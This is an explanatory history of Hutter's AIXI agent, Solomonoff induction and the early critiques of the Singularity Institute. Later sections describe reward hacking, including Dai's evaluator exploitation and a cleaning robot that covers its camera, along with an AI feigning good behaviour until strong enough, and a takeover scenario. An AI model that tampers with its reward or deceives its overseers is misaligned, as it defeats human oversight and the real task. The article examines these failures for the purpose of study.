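# AIXI and the Legg–Hutter Definition of Intelligence as Expected Reward Maximization

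## The ideas AIXI combined: expected reward, programs as hypotheses, and a preference for short programs

AIXI is a mathematical description of an agent that learns about unknown surroundings and acts in them to collect as much reward as possible. Marcus Hutter published it in 2000. The agent starts from every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to those that a short program can express, and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter used the same mathematics to define intelligence as a system's expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, drew on this work in its arguments about advanced AI. Critics object that the results depend on an arbitrary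 choice of programming language, that such an agent would seize control of its own reward signal, and that the mathematics places the agent outside the world it acts on.

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, offered AIXI, an agent that nobody can build, as an exact statement of the problem of AI as a whole. To show why such a statement is useful, he asked the reader to suppose that computing power were unlimited. Perfect chess would then be trivial, because a program could search every game to its end, but driving a car would not be, because nobody has stated that problem exactly enough for a search to begin. The ideas AIXI combines are much older, and Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, credited them to seven people, from the Greek philosopher Epicurus to Richard Bellman, whose equation is the core of the theory of sequential decisions.

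### Choosing by expected reward

The expected value of an uncertain payment is the sum of each possible amount multiplied by its probability. A ticket that pays 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3. An agent that maximizes expected value therefore prefers the ticket to a guaranteed payment of 2, even though the ticket pays nothing seven times in ten.

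Hutter's agent faces such choices repeatedly. In each cycle the agent sends an action to its environment, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a number. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, April 2000) models the agent and environment as two computing machines connected by two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape and reads its percepts from the other. Each machine also has a working tape that the other cannot read or change.

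A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history of actions and percepts. Many learning methods reduce the history to a small set of recurring "states", so that the agent can do better when it meets the same state again. Hutter did not assume that this is possible. He had in mind a lifetime of about 2^32 cycles and about 2^65536 possible pairs of action and percept, so almost nothing would happen twice.

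The agent also needs a horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards it counts. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards, while another gives nothing now but has a 0.8 probability of giving 5 on the next step. An agent with a horizon of one step takes the first action. With a horizon of two steps, it takes the second, whose expected reward is 0.8 × 5 = 4. Hutter used chess as an example. If the only reward arrives when the agent wins a game, an agent that looks one move ahead finds nearly all moves equally worthless. Even with a finer reward based on counting pieces, it would play very badly.

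A policy running in one environment receives some total reward up to the horizon. The policy's value is the average of these totals over all possible environments, weighted by each environment's probability. The best policy is the one with the highest value. The probabilities can represent real randomness in the environment or the agent's ignorance about which environment it is in, and the calculation is the same either way.

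Hutter defined the agent's utility as the sum of its future rewards. This is a special case, since a utility function can be any rule that scores whole histories or states of the world. For example, a utility function could score a chess program by the position on the board, whether or not anyone reports that position to the program. A reward maximizer's utility depends only on the rewards it receives. If an operator sends a 1 for each win, the agent maximizes the 1s, and winning matters only as a way to get them. Hutter let the environment set the reward for a practical reason. He wrote that humans would eventually be the environment and would want to dictate to the system what is good and what is wrong.

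Maximizing expected reward was already standard decision theory in 2000, as Hutter said. It requires the probabilities of possible outcomes, which an agent in an unknown environment doesn't have.

### Programs and their lengths

Assigning probabilities to hypotheses requires a list of hypotheses, and AIXI's list consists of computer programs. The mathematics of programs goes back to 1936, when Alan Turing described what is now called a Turing machine. It has an endless tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules that determine what the head writes and which way it moves. Despite its simplicity, the machine appears able to carry out any procedure that a person could follow by fixed rules, a claim known as the Church–Turing thesis. This thesis allows researchers to use "Turing machine" as a formal substitute for "program", whatever language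 the program is written in.

A universal Turing machine reads a coded description of any other Turing machine, followed by that machine's input, and then does what the other machine would have done. It works like the interpreter of a programming language. There are infinitely many universal machines, and the length of a program depends on which one it is written for, so measuring that length requires first fixing one of them as the reference machine.

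The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine U print x:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) compares two strings of a thousand digits. The first is all 9s, and a one-line loop prints it. The second is random, and the shortest program for it is essentially a print command containing all thousand digits. The phrase "a random thousand-digit number" is also short, but it fits an enormous number of strings, so it doesn't identify any particular one.

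Nearly all strings, like the random one, have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2^n strings of n bits and far fewer programs that are much shorter than n bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. A short program is therefore a sign of structure in the string, at least if the reference machine has no peculiar string built into it. Switching to another machine changes the length of the shortest program by at most the length of a translator between the two machines' languages.

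### Predicting with every program at once

Epicurus held that we should keep every explanation consistent with the evidence, while William of Ockham is remembered for advising us to keep only the simplest. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), Ray Solomonoff found a way to follow both. He assigned prior probabilities to sequences of symbols based on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine produce them, with shorter inputs counting for more.

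In its modern form the method treats the data as a string of bits and asks what comes next.

1. List all programs for the reference machine.
2. Give a program of length n the weight 2^(−n), which is the chance of typing it by n flips of a fair coin.
3. Discard every program whose output contradicts the data.
4. Rescale the remaining weights so that they sum to 1, and let each program vote on the next bit with its share.

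No program in the code may be the beginning of another, so the starting weights add up to at most 1.

Suppose that the data so far are 0101, and that a toy machine has only four programs:

| Program | Length in bits | Starting weight | Share after 0101 | Share after 01010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 forever | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat 01 forever | 4 | 1/16 | 8/11 | 8/9 |
| Print 0101, then 1 forever | 6 | 1/64 | 2/11 | 0 |
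| Print 01010, then 0 forever | 7 | 1/128 | 1/11 | 1/9 |

The shortest program had the largest weight at the start, but the second bit eliminated it. Of the three remaining programs, the 4-bit and 7-bit ones both predict 0 next, so the method gives 0 a probability of 8/11 + 1/11 = 9/11, or about 82 percent. If the next bit is 0, the 6-bit program is eliminated too. The last two programs predict different bits after that, and the method gives 1 a probability of 8/9. The method keeps every program that fits the data so far, as Epicurus advised, and gives shorter programs more weight, following Ockham's preference for simplicity.

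A real reference machine has infinitely many programs, and the Solomonoff probability M(x) of a string x is the total weight of those whose output begins with x. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is then M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x).

Rathmanner and Hutter derived the weight 2^(−n) for an n-bit program by treating all bit strings alike. Take all bit strings of some great length, say 1,000, and give each the same probability. A 10-bit program leaves 990 bits that the machine never reads, so 2^990 of the strings amount to that program. A 20-bit program corresponds to only 2^980 strings. The shorter program is therefore 2^10 times as probable, which is exactly the ratio of the two weights. Rathmanner and Hutter took this to be a fundamental justification of Ockham's razor, which may overstate the result. Some decline with length is unavoidable, because only finitely many programs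 can each have a probability above any given level. But the exact rate of one half per bit comes from giving all bit strings the same probability, and which strings encode which hypotheses depends on the reference machine.

The same scheme covers worlds that involve chance. One can list programs that compute probabilities instead of printing one definite string, such as a rule for a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, and weight each rule by 2 to the power of minus its Kolmogorov complexity. The two versions agree up to a constant factor. Hutter defined AIXI using programs that respond to each action in a definite way, and gave the version with probabilities as an equivalent alternative.

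### What the method guarantees, and why no machine can run it

The 1964 paper offered few rigorous results, as Solomonoff acknowledged in its abstract. The main rigorous result came in 1978, when he proved that his predictions converge with probability 1 to the true probabilities whenever the data come from a computable probability distribution. The result doesn't require that the distribution be known, that the data be independent draws, or that their pattern stay the same over time.

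If a 100-bit program generates the data without randomness, the bound takes a simple form. At each step, the probability that the method gives to the correct next bit may fall short of 1. Over the infinite sequence, these shortfalls add up to at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69, so they must shrink towards zero.

The bound does not specify when the mistakes occur. A sequence can look simple for a very long time and then change, and the complexity of the true program already includes the bits needed to specify that change. The bound on future errors can also become much tighter as the predictor sees more of the sequence. Rathmanner and Hutter imagined a sequence that repeats one picture whose shortest description takes a million bits. At first, the theorem allows errors on the order of a million. Once the picture has appeared in full, a short instruction to copy it describes the rest of the sequence,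 so the bound on future errors falls to a small number.

The theorem assumes that the sequence comes from a computable source. Rathmanner and Hutter considered this a very weak assumption, since every physical theory in use seems to satisfy it. They also showed that if any computable predictor does well on an uncomputable source, Solomonoff's does too. The method is weaker on short sequences, where the choice of reference machine can determine the prediction, and they granted that it may do worse there than an ordinary specialized method.

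The larger drawback is that nobody can carry out the third step of the recipe, because discarding a program requires knowing what it prints. A program that has run for a million years and printed nothing may be stuck in an endless loop, or it may be about to print the data. Turing proved that no general procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, and the same obstacle arises here. One can run all programs side by side and add the weight of each as it produces the data. The running total climbs towards M(x), but nobody can tell at any stage how much is still missing. Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed for the same reason. A search can find shorter and shorter programs for a string, but it cannot, in general, establish that no shorter one exists.

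Solomonoff maintained in a 2009 abstract, reprinted in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, that the incomputability of his probability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". He had earlier described it as a gold standard for judging computable methods. It works well as a standard of comparison, but his claim about practical prediction is harder to accept, because a workable approximation has to leave out most programs and the 1978 guarantee covers the full list. Rathmanner and Hutter, though warm advocates of the method, called the existing approximations either infeasible or fairly crude.

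### Prediction without action

Even with unlimited computing power, Solomonoff's method would only make predictions. Hutter distinguished passive problems from active ones. In a passive problem, such as forecasting the weather or classifying photographs, the answer given does not affect what is observed next. These problems reduce to predicting a sequence, and Hutter regarded them as essentially solved, computation aside. In an active problem, the choices made affect what happens next or what is learned. For example, each move in a game changes what the opponent does next, and someone looking for the lowest point of an unknown function in as few trials as possible learns different things depending on which points they try.

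In active problems, an agent may have to accept a poor reward now to learn something or to reach a position where better rewards are available. Neither a rule for predicting the next bit nor the convergence theorem includes an instruction to do this. The theorem covers only the data that actually arrive, and an agent that never tries an action never receives the data that would correct its beliefs about that action.

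By 2000, decision theory could select the best action when the true probabilities were known, and Solomonoff's theory could approach the true probabilities for an observer who did not act. Hutter proposed extending Solomonoff's mixture of programs to environments that react to actions, and using it in place of the true probabilities in decision theory.

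## Hutter's universal agent, 2000 to 2005

Hutter set out AIXI in a long report, a short paper and a book. The report is dated April 2000 and gives an address in Munich. In it, Hutter wrote the agent's name as AIξ, where the Greek letter ξ (xi) stands for a mixture of programs like Solomonoff's, and in a footnote he asked readers to say "aixi" and write AIXI. By December 2000 he was working at IDSIA, an AI research institute near Lugano, Switzerland. There he condensed the report into *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, December 2000), which he published under almost the same title at the European Conference on Machine Learning in 2001. Hutter later posted a reviewer's comment on the paper: "If claims are true, this could be the foundation of a theory" that might inspire AI for years or even decades. *Universal Artificial Intelligence*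 (Hutter, 2005) expanded the theory to 300 pages.

### An agent that already knows its environment

Hutter started with an easier case, in which the agent knows the true probability of every percept the environment could produce after every possible history and action. He called this agent AIμ, where μ (mu) stands for the true probabilities.

AIμ plans backwards from the last step of its life. For each situation it could be in at that step, it finds the action with the highest expected reward. It then does the same for the second-last step, where the value of an action is the expected immediate reward plus the expected value of taking the best action at the last step. It repeats this until it reaches the present. Computer scientists call the procedure expectimax because it alternates between taking expectations and maxima.

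By construction, no other policy has a higher expected reward in the environment μ. Hutter wrote that there was "nothing remarkable or new" in this part. A designer can supply μ for blackjack, where the probabilities follow from the rules and the cards, but not for an unknown environment. Reinforcement learning methods usually try to estimate μ from experience. Hutter instead replaced μ with ξ and left the rest of the calculation unchanged.

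### The AIXI formula

At step k, after the actions a₁ to aₖ₋₁ and the percepts x₁ to xₖ₋₁, AIXI takes the action

aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{xₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{xₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = x₁…xₘ} 2^(−length(q))

Here rₖ is the reward in the percept xₖ, and m is the agent's last step. U is the reference machine, which runs a program q on the agent's actions and outputs percepts. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

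For each complete sequence of actions and percepts from step 1 to step m, the innermost sum adds up the weights of the programs that would output exactly those percepts when given those actions. The first k−1 steps have already happened and are therefore fixed, so any program that would have produced different percepts in those steps is permanently excluded. AIXI learns only by excluding programs in this way, as does Solomonoff's predictor.

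AIXI multiplies this weight by the total reward in the story from step k to step m. It leaves out earlier rewards because no action can change them. The weights do not add up to 1, but dividing them all by the same number would not change which action is best.

The alternating sums and maxima come next. The sum over xₘ averages over what the environment might return at the last step, and the maximum over aₘ assumes the agent will choose its last action well. Each earlier step, back to k, has the same pair. The order matters because the agent sees each percept before it chooses its next action, so it can react to what it has learned, which it could not do if it had to fix all its actions in advance.

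The "arg max" at the far left selects the best action, whereas "max" would give only that action's value. AIXI performs the action, receives the actual percept, adds both to its history, and repeats the calculation.

### Why AIXI explores

Suppose only two programs fit the history so far. Under q1, which is 3 bits long, action A gives a reward of 0.5 and action B gives 0 at every step. Under q2, which is 5 bits long, A also gives 0.5, but B gives 1. The weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 when rescaled to sum to 1.

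With one step left, A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so AIXI takes A.

With ten steps left, choosing A every time gives 10 × 0.5 = 5.0. Suppose the agent tries B first instead. If q2 is true, the reward is 1, which rules out q1, and the agent keeps choosing B for a total of 10. If q1 is true, the reward is 0, which rules out q2, and the agent returns to A for the other nine steps and collects 4.5. The expected total is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 5.6, so AIXI tries B.

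| Steps left | A throughout | B first, then whichever is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.6 |

The two plans are equal at four steps, and with more than four, AIXI explores. It tries B immediately because waiting would leave fewer steps in which to use the result. Many learning methods need a separate rule for exploration, such as taking a random action now and then, but in AIXI exploration follows from the formula. Hutter expected most, if not all, problems of balancing exploration against exploitation to disappear with a long enough horizon and a general enough prior.

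The gain comes from alternating sums and maxima. An agent that had to commit to ten actions in advance would compare 0.5 with 0.2 at every step and choose A ten times.

How readily AIXI explores also depends on the programs' lengths. In this example, it tries B only if more than 2² = 4 steps remain, where the exponent is the difference in length in bits. If q2 were 13 bits long instead of 5, AIXI would try B only if more than 1,024 steps remained.

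AIμ never has to experiment here. If q2 is the true environment, both AIμ and AIXI take B from the start and collect 10 in ten steps. If q1 is true, AIμ collects 5.0 and AIXI 4.5, because AIXI uses one step to try B. With only three steps left, AIXI stays with A. If q2 is true, it then collects 1.5, where AIμ would collect 3. AIXI also never discovers that B is better, since A gives a reward of 0.5 under both programs.

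### How far ahead to look

The horizon can determine what the agent does, so someone has to choose it. Hutter called this choice the only significant arbitrariness in the model, and thought the choice of reference machine mattered only slightly. If the designer knows how long the agent will run, the agent should count every reward until the end, but usually the designer doesn't know.

One common solution is to give each reward a fixed fraction less weight than the one before it. This works mathematically, but it imposes a fixed time scale, because rewards beyond a certain point in the future hardly count. A horizon that grows in proportion to the agent's age avoids this. Hutter saw some appeal in such a horizon because people aged k years seldom plan more than about k years ahead. But he was uncomfortable with limiting the agent's foresight from the start.

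Hutter described an environment in which an agent with an infinite horizon never collects any reward. Action 0 gives no reward, but taking it n times in a row lets the agent later collect a reward of 1 for each of n² uses of action 1. An agent with a lifetime of 110 steps does best to wait for 10 steps and then collect 100 rewards. An agent with no last step can always gain by waiting longer, so it waits forever. AIμ fails in the same way, so replacing μ with ξ does not cause the problem. In 2001 Hutter still wasn't sure whether the choice of horizon would turn out to be a central topic for the theory, or was marginal as long as the horizon was large and simple to describe.

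### What Hutter claimed and what he proved

In the abstract of the April report, Hutter promised "strong arguments" that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". An agent is unbiased if its design does not depend on the environment it will face. In the text, he defined two terms to make this claim more specific. A model is universal if it is unbiased and can solve any solvable problem and learn any learnable task. A universal model is universally optimal if no program can solve problems or learn tasks significantly faster, measured in interaction steps rather than computing time.

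Hutter wrote that "we expect" AIXI to be universally optimal, and called this his main claim. The 2001 paper repeats the wording. Neither text contains a proof. Hutter explained that he had trouble stating what one could expect of a universally optimal agent, and that "we cannot have a proof if we don't know what to prove".

Hutter also defined an ordering of agents by intelligence. One policy ranks at least as high as another if, after every possible history, its expected reward under ξ is at least as high. AIXI ranks highest by definition, because it is the policy that maximizes expected reward under ξ. Hutter acknowledged that this would establish universal optimality only if someone proved that the ordering was a reliable measure of intelligence, though he firmly believed that it was.

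Hutter's proofs in 2000 were mainly about prediction. He assumed that the true environment μ is computable and compared the probabilities that ξ and μ give to each percept. The expected sum of the squared differences over all steps is at most about ln 2 × K(μ), where K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment. This extends Solomonoff's 1978 result to environments that respond to actions. AIXI's predictions about the results of its own actions therefore become accurate.

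Accurate forecasts do not guarantee the best actions. Hutter explained in December 2000 that an agent's choice also depends on its forecasts for the actions it rejects and so never tests. In the example above, the agent with three steps left correctly predicts that A will give a reward of 0.5, but it remains wrong about B.

### Traps and other hard environments

One of Hutter's own examples shows that no proof could have closed this gap for every environment. The agent has two possible actions at the first step. In one environment, the first action leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 at every step, and the second leads to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever. In the other environment, the outcomes are swapped. An agent that knows which environment it is in gets the maximum reward. An agent that doesn't know will get nothing in one of the two environments, whichever action it takes. If it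 tosses a coin, it gets half the maximum on average in each. Greater intelligence would not help, because the agent has no evidence before it chooses and can't reverse the choice afterward.

In a second example, one action out of a million gives a reward of 1, the others give 0, and none is irreversible. Specifying the rewarded action takes only about 20 bits, so the environment is simple. Yet whatever fixed order the agent tries the actions in, the rewarded one could come last, after 999,999 failures. In a deterministic prediction problem with 20 bits of complexity, Solomonoff's method would make a number of errors roughly proportional to 20, but an acting agent's errors can grow like 2 to the power of the complexity. Hutter concluded that no useful guarantee for such an agent could depend on the environment's complexity alone.

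He therefore looked for weaker standards. One, in the April report, was to follow AIXI along its own history and count the steps at which AIμ, in the same position, would have acted differently. The wrong first move then counts as one error, and an agent in hell makes no further errors that matter, since all its actions are equally worthless. Hutter thought this fairer, because the agent had too little information to choose correctly. The standard is also very lenient, because an agent can score almost perfectly and receive no reward. He claimed that AIXI's share of wrong decisions would tend to zero in every environment "of relevance", a qualifier he added because he couldn't exclude strange exceptions.

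The 2002 conference paper *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments Based on Bayes-Mixtures* contains two firmer results. One is Pareto optimality, which Hutter listed among AIXI's properties in 2003. It means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. This follows because such a policy would have a higher weighted average over all environments than AIXI, which already has the highest. But the property excludes little. In the example of heaven and hell, always taking the first action and always taking the second are both Pareto optimal. A 2015 proof showed that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class consists of all computable environments.

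The other result concerns classes of environments in which an agent can learn to do well. Suppose that some single policy works throughout the class, in the sense that its average reward per step approaches that of the fully informed agent as the lifetime grows. Then an agent that maximizes expected reward over a mixture of that class will do so too. The argument again uses averages:

- The mixture agent's shortfall, averaged over the class with the mixture's weights, is no larger than the other policy's.
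- The other policy's average shortfall shrinks to zero.
- No shortfall can be negative, because nothing beats the fully informed agent, so the mixture agent's shortfall must shrink to zero in each environment separately.

This theorem is useful when the agent can recover from its mistakes, for instance because it can always return to any of a limited number of situations. The theorem gives no guarantee for AIXI. AIXI's mixture contains every computable environment, including both versions of heaven and hell, so no policy can meet the theorem's condition.

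Hutter claimed more in his summaries than these theorems prove. The web page for *Universal Artificial Intelligence* cites "strong arguments" that AIXI "behaves optimally in any computable environment". On the ordinary reading, this is false if environments with traps count. The same page offers a prize of 100 to 500 euros for proving bounds on AIXI's reward within a finite time or related optimality properties, and calls this one of the core open questions about AIXI. In 2012 Hutter put "solution" in quotation marks when he described AIXI as a mathematical solution of the AI problem, and wrote that it would learn "likely better" than any other unbiased agent.

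### Games, minimization and teaching as reward problems

Hutter had no general proof, so much of his case rested on showing that familiar AI problems fit the model. He first described each problem in terms of actions, observations and rewards, and checked that AIμ solved it. He then asked what would change for AIXI, which has to learn the rules.

In chess, the agent's actions are its moves and its observations are the opponent's moves. At the end of the game, it receives a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Against a perfect opponent, AIμ plays minimax, the standard strategy in which each player assumes the best reply from the other. AIXI starts without knowing the rules, so it needs many games. A result with three possible values carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of information, so a game that takes 1,000 bits to describe would require more than 600 rounds. The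 real number would be far higher, because a beginner loses nearly every time and another loss provides almost no information.

Hutter thought that learning even noughts and crosses in a realistic time would require more frequent rewards, and suggested rewarding roughly the better half of the agent's moves. But an agent that has learned the game may do better than minimax against a weak opponent, because it can also learn the opponent's habits. If the agent's total number of moves is fixed, it also gains by winning quickly, because it can then play more games.

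In function minimization, the agent looks for the input that makes some quantity as small as possible, such as the cheapest design for a car. Each action is a trial, and the reward is minus the resulting value. Hutter used a small example to show why looking only one step ahead fails. There are two inputs, and each may have the value 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. The agent tries the first input and gets 2. The average for the untried input is 2.5, so an agent that minimizes only the next value repeats the first input forever. An agent that minimizes the total over all remaining trials will test the second input if it has more than three trials left, because if the value turns out to be 1, it can use that input in every later trial.

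The agent must also be able to learn from its rewards what the task is. If only the final trial counts, AIXI gets no useful reward until the task is over, so it can't learn before then that it should be minimizing the function. To fix this, Hutter repeated the task with different functions.

The most surprising case is supervised learning, in which a teacher gives examples with the right answers. Suppose the teacher shows the agent pairs, each consisting of an object and its name, and sometimes shows an object alone. The agent earns a reward of 1 for naming that object correctly. AIXI learns from the examples as well as the rewards, which is faster than learning from the rewards alone, because it weighs programs by whether they reproduce all its percepts, including the examples. After enough examples, the short programs that do so have the relation between objects and names built into them.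 AIXI then needs the rewards only to learn that it should reply with the missing name.

Hutter estimated that learning this rule takes a fixed amount of information, however complicated the relation is. If the teacher only asked questions and never gave examples, the agent would have to learn the whole relation from the rewards. He presented this as a motivating argument and did not prove it.

These translations work only if the rewards remain tied to the task, and Hutter remarked that an agent might manipulate the rewards. Translating a problem also doesn't make it easier to compute. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a set of towns, which a computer can in principle find by checking every route. Hutter admitted that using AIXI to solve it would replace a hard problem with an uncomputable one.

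### AIXItl, a computable version

AIXI is uncomputable for the same reason as Solomonoff's method. Hutter reported that an obvious remedy, putting a time limit on the programs that describe environments, was suitable for prediction but failed for AIXI.

His computable variant, AIXItl, searches through policies instead. It relies on the assumption, which he considered basic to AI research, that some program of moderate length l, using moderate computing time t per action, would behave intelligently. If so, a computer could run every program within those limits and use the best output. Hutter compared this to monkeys at typewriters, one of which eventually produces Shakespeare, though the hard part is selecting the right output.

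AIXItl requires each program to output, along with its action, a rating that estimates the program's expected future reward under ξ. If AIXItl accepted every rating, a program that printed a huge number would always be chosen. It therefore admits only programs with a mathematical proof that their ratings never exceed their true expected reward under ξ. That reward is uncomputable, but a proof can still establish a lower bound on it, just as one can prove that an infinite sum of positive terms exceeds 10 without knowing the total.

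The algorithm works as follows:

1. Write out every string of bits up to a chosen proof length, and check whether it is a valid proof that some program never overrates itself. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
2. Discard all programs longer than l bits.
3. Give each remaining program a time limit of t for each action. A program that exceeds the limit receives the lowest possible rating for that step.
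4. Run every remaining program on the history so far.
5. Take the action of the program with the highest rating, receive the next percept, and return to stage 4.

The first three stages run only once, but the time they need grows exponentially with the chosen proof length. Each action then takes time of order t × 2^l, because the agent runs about 2^l programs for up to time t each. A 100-bit program is only about as long as a dozen characters of text, but there are about 10^30 programs of that length.

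Hutter called AIXItl superior to any other agent with the same limits on time and length, but the theorem behind this claim is narrower. It covers any program of at most l bits that uses at most time t per action and has a sufficiently short proof that it never overrates itself. At every step, the action AIXItl takes has a rating at least as high as that program's. These ratings are guaranteed minimum values of expected reward under ξ, so the theorem does not compare the rewards that two agents would collect in a particular world.

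The theorem also leaves out any good program that doesn't rate its own actions, and any program whose ratings are honest but have no short proof. Hutter listed both limitations, together with the long setup time. He also noted that the highest-rated program can change from one step to the next, so each program may have to continue from a history that others partly produced. AIXItl uses about 2^l times as much computing time as the programs in the comparison, so the theorem doesn't show that it's the best agent for the computing time it uses.

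As the limits on program length, computing time and proof length grow, AIXItl's behaviour approaches AIXI's. Hutter concluded that if an AI problem has a computable solution, then, roughly speaking, AIXItl is such a solution. Levin search, an older method of finding programs that solve a given problem, has the same factor of 2^l in its computing time, but researchers had applied it successfully to a variety of problems. Hutter hoped that a direct implementation of AIXItl might also work in toy environments.

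Hutter conceded that he seemed to have moved the AI problem to a different level without solving it, but argued that reducing it to "(mere) computational questions" was a substantial result. He expected that removing the factor of 2^l without losing universality would be very difficult.

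## The first objections and the Singularity Institute, 2001 to 2005

Hutter believed he had reduced AI to a problem of computing power. Two early critics, Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued that AIXI had faults that unlimited computing power would not fix. Dai objected that the model leaves the agent's real goals outside the agent, in whatever process gives the reward. Yudkowsky argued that AIXI would fail at a kind of cooperation that people can manage. He also argued that an AI could seem to learn good behaviour from its teachers until it was strong enough to do without them.

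### What the Singularity Institute believed before it took up AIXI

Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, two internet entrepreneurs. He wrote in 2003 that he had originally expected AI development to be hard to get badly wrong, which would have left him free to concentrate on building it. By June 2001 he had changed his mind, and he wrote in the nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) that the future of humanity was at stake.

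Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them, once it is advanced enough to make plans in the real world. The term describes the AI's behavior and implies no particular internal mechanism. He expected that such systems might quickly improve far beyond the human level. He therefore ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it might work at first but would fail later. He also thought designers should assume they could not restrain the AI by force. These conditions already count against a scheme in which an AI behaves well only because its teachers can outwit or overpower it.

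Yudkowsky illustrated his view of goals with an imaginary planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents but disagree about which side is safer. A perfectly Friendly traffic controller would direct cars to whichever side produced fewer accidents, even if its programmer had backed the other one. An AI that maximized the programmer's approval would direct them to the side the programmer backed. Yudkowsky also wrote that a perfect Friendly AI would act well even if all its programmers had defined "Friendly" wrongly.

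Yudkowsky also considered an AI that someone asks to settle the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved mathematical problem. The AI turns the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. He pointed out that everyone who hears this story recognizes the behaviour as unfriendly. If designers could build an AI that fully understood the judgement people use to recognize this, he thought, they might not have to compromise.

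In the same work, Yudkowsky discussed pain and pleasure in a chapter on selfishness as a product of evolution, gave a "Bayesian" account of reinforcement, and included wireheading among the failures to guard against in a self-improving AI. The institute's interest in wireheading and its distrust of safeguards that a clever AI could outgrow therefore did not come from AIXI, which instead gave Yudkowsky an exact case on which to test beliefs he already held. As late as 2003, he said that he had not thought very hard about AIXI, although he had noticed three fundamental differences from his own ideas as soon as he read its definition.

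### Dai's objection: the goals are in the environment

On 24 April 2002 Hutter wrote to the Everything List, a mailing list that the computer engineer Wei Dai had started to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist. Hutter introduced AIXI as a decision maker that "makes optimal decisions in any environment", assuming only that a computable probability distribution governs the environment, and said he would welcome discussion of the work. Dai (2002) replied the next day in *Re: decision theory papers*.

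Dai observed that an agent presumably has objectives other than a large sum of numbers. In Hutter's model, those objectives exist only in the part of the environment that evaluates the agent's actions and decides how much reward to send. Dai argued that unless this evaluator is as intelligent as the agent, the agent will exploit the evaluator's weaknesses and collect rewards without achieving anything real. He compared this to drug abuse, in which a chemical produces the feeling of reward without any of the things that normally cause it. In his view, assuming a sufficiently intelligent evaluator only moves the problem elsewhere.

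Suppose a cleaning robot is evaluated by a camera and a program that looks for dirt. The robot gets a reward of 1 at every step in which the program finds none. Cleaning the floor takes ten steps, and covering the lens takes one. With 100 steps to go, cleaning earns 90 and covering the lens earns 99, so a reward maximizer covers the lens. The designer can improve the program so that it detects a covered lens, but after each repair the designer still has to anticipate the robot's next trick, such as putting a photograph of a clean floor in front of the camera.

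Dai's condition that the evaluator must match the agent's intelligence is stricter than some tasks require. If the agent has to factor a large number, the evaluator can check the answer just by multiplying the factors, however ingenious the agent's method. But this works because the answer contains everything the evaluator needs to know, which isn't true of tasks like running a hospital or cleaning a house. Even a perfect evaluator has to send its verdict to the agent through some physical channel, which the agent may be able to take control of.

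Dai proposed moving the evaluation into the agent. The agent would then need objectives about the internal state of the environment, not only about the information it receives. Without such objectives, he wrote, nobody could explain why people care about things they will never see, such as what happens after they die. In the terms used here, he wanted a utility function that scores states of the world and a universal decision procedure that could pursue any such function the way AIXI pursues reward.

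He expected this to be very difficult, because there was little theory about the internal states of programs in general. AIXI needs only a program's output. One program might compute a whole town and send the agent the view from a camera in the main square, while another computes only the camera's pictures. If both send the same percepts and rewards in response to the same actions, it makes no difference to AIXI which one is true. But an agent that wants the townspeople to be well has to judge which program it is dealing with, then find the people among the unlabeled symbols on that program's working tape. Different programs could also store the same town in very different ways.

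Hutter did not respond to the post, as Dai recalled years later.

### Was efficiency all that AIXI lacked?

The longer argument took place on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle a wide range of problems. Its central figure was Ben Goertzel, who had been chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind and was now building a system called Novamente. He had called *Creating Friendly AI* the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. He also admired Hutter's work, and in November 2002 he explained its importance to the list. Hutter later posted parts of the discussion on his website as *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*.

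Goertzel defined intelligence as "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments". He argued that the details of the definition often matter little, as long as it describes a system maximizing some quantity as it interacts with its surroundings. He took Hutter to have shown that, under any such definition, creating AGI is basically a matter of saving time and memory. He illustrated this with a simple three-part system. A data store records everything the system has sensed and its internal states. A main program controls its behaviour. A "metaprogram" searches all programs below some length for the one with the highest expected score, given the stored data, and installs it as the main program.

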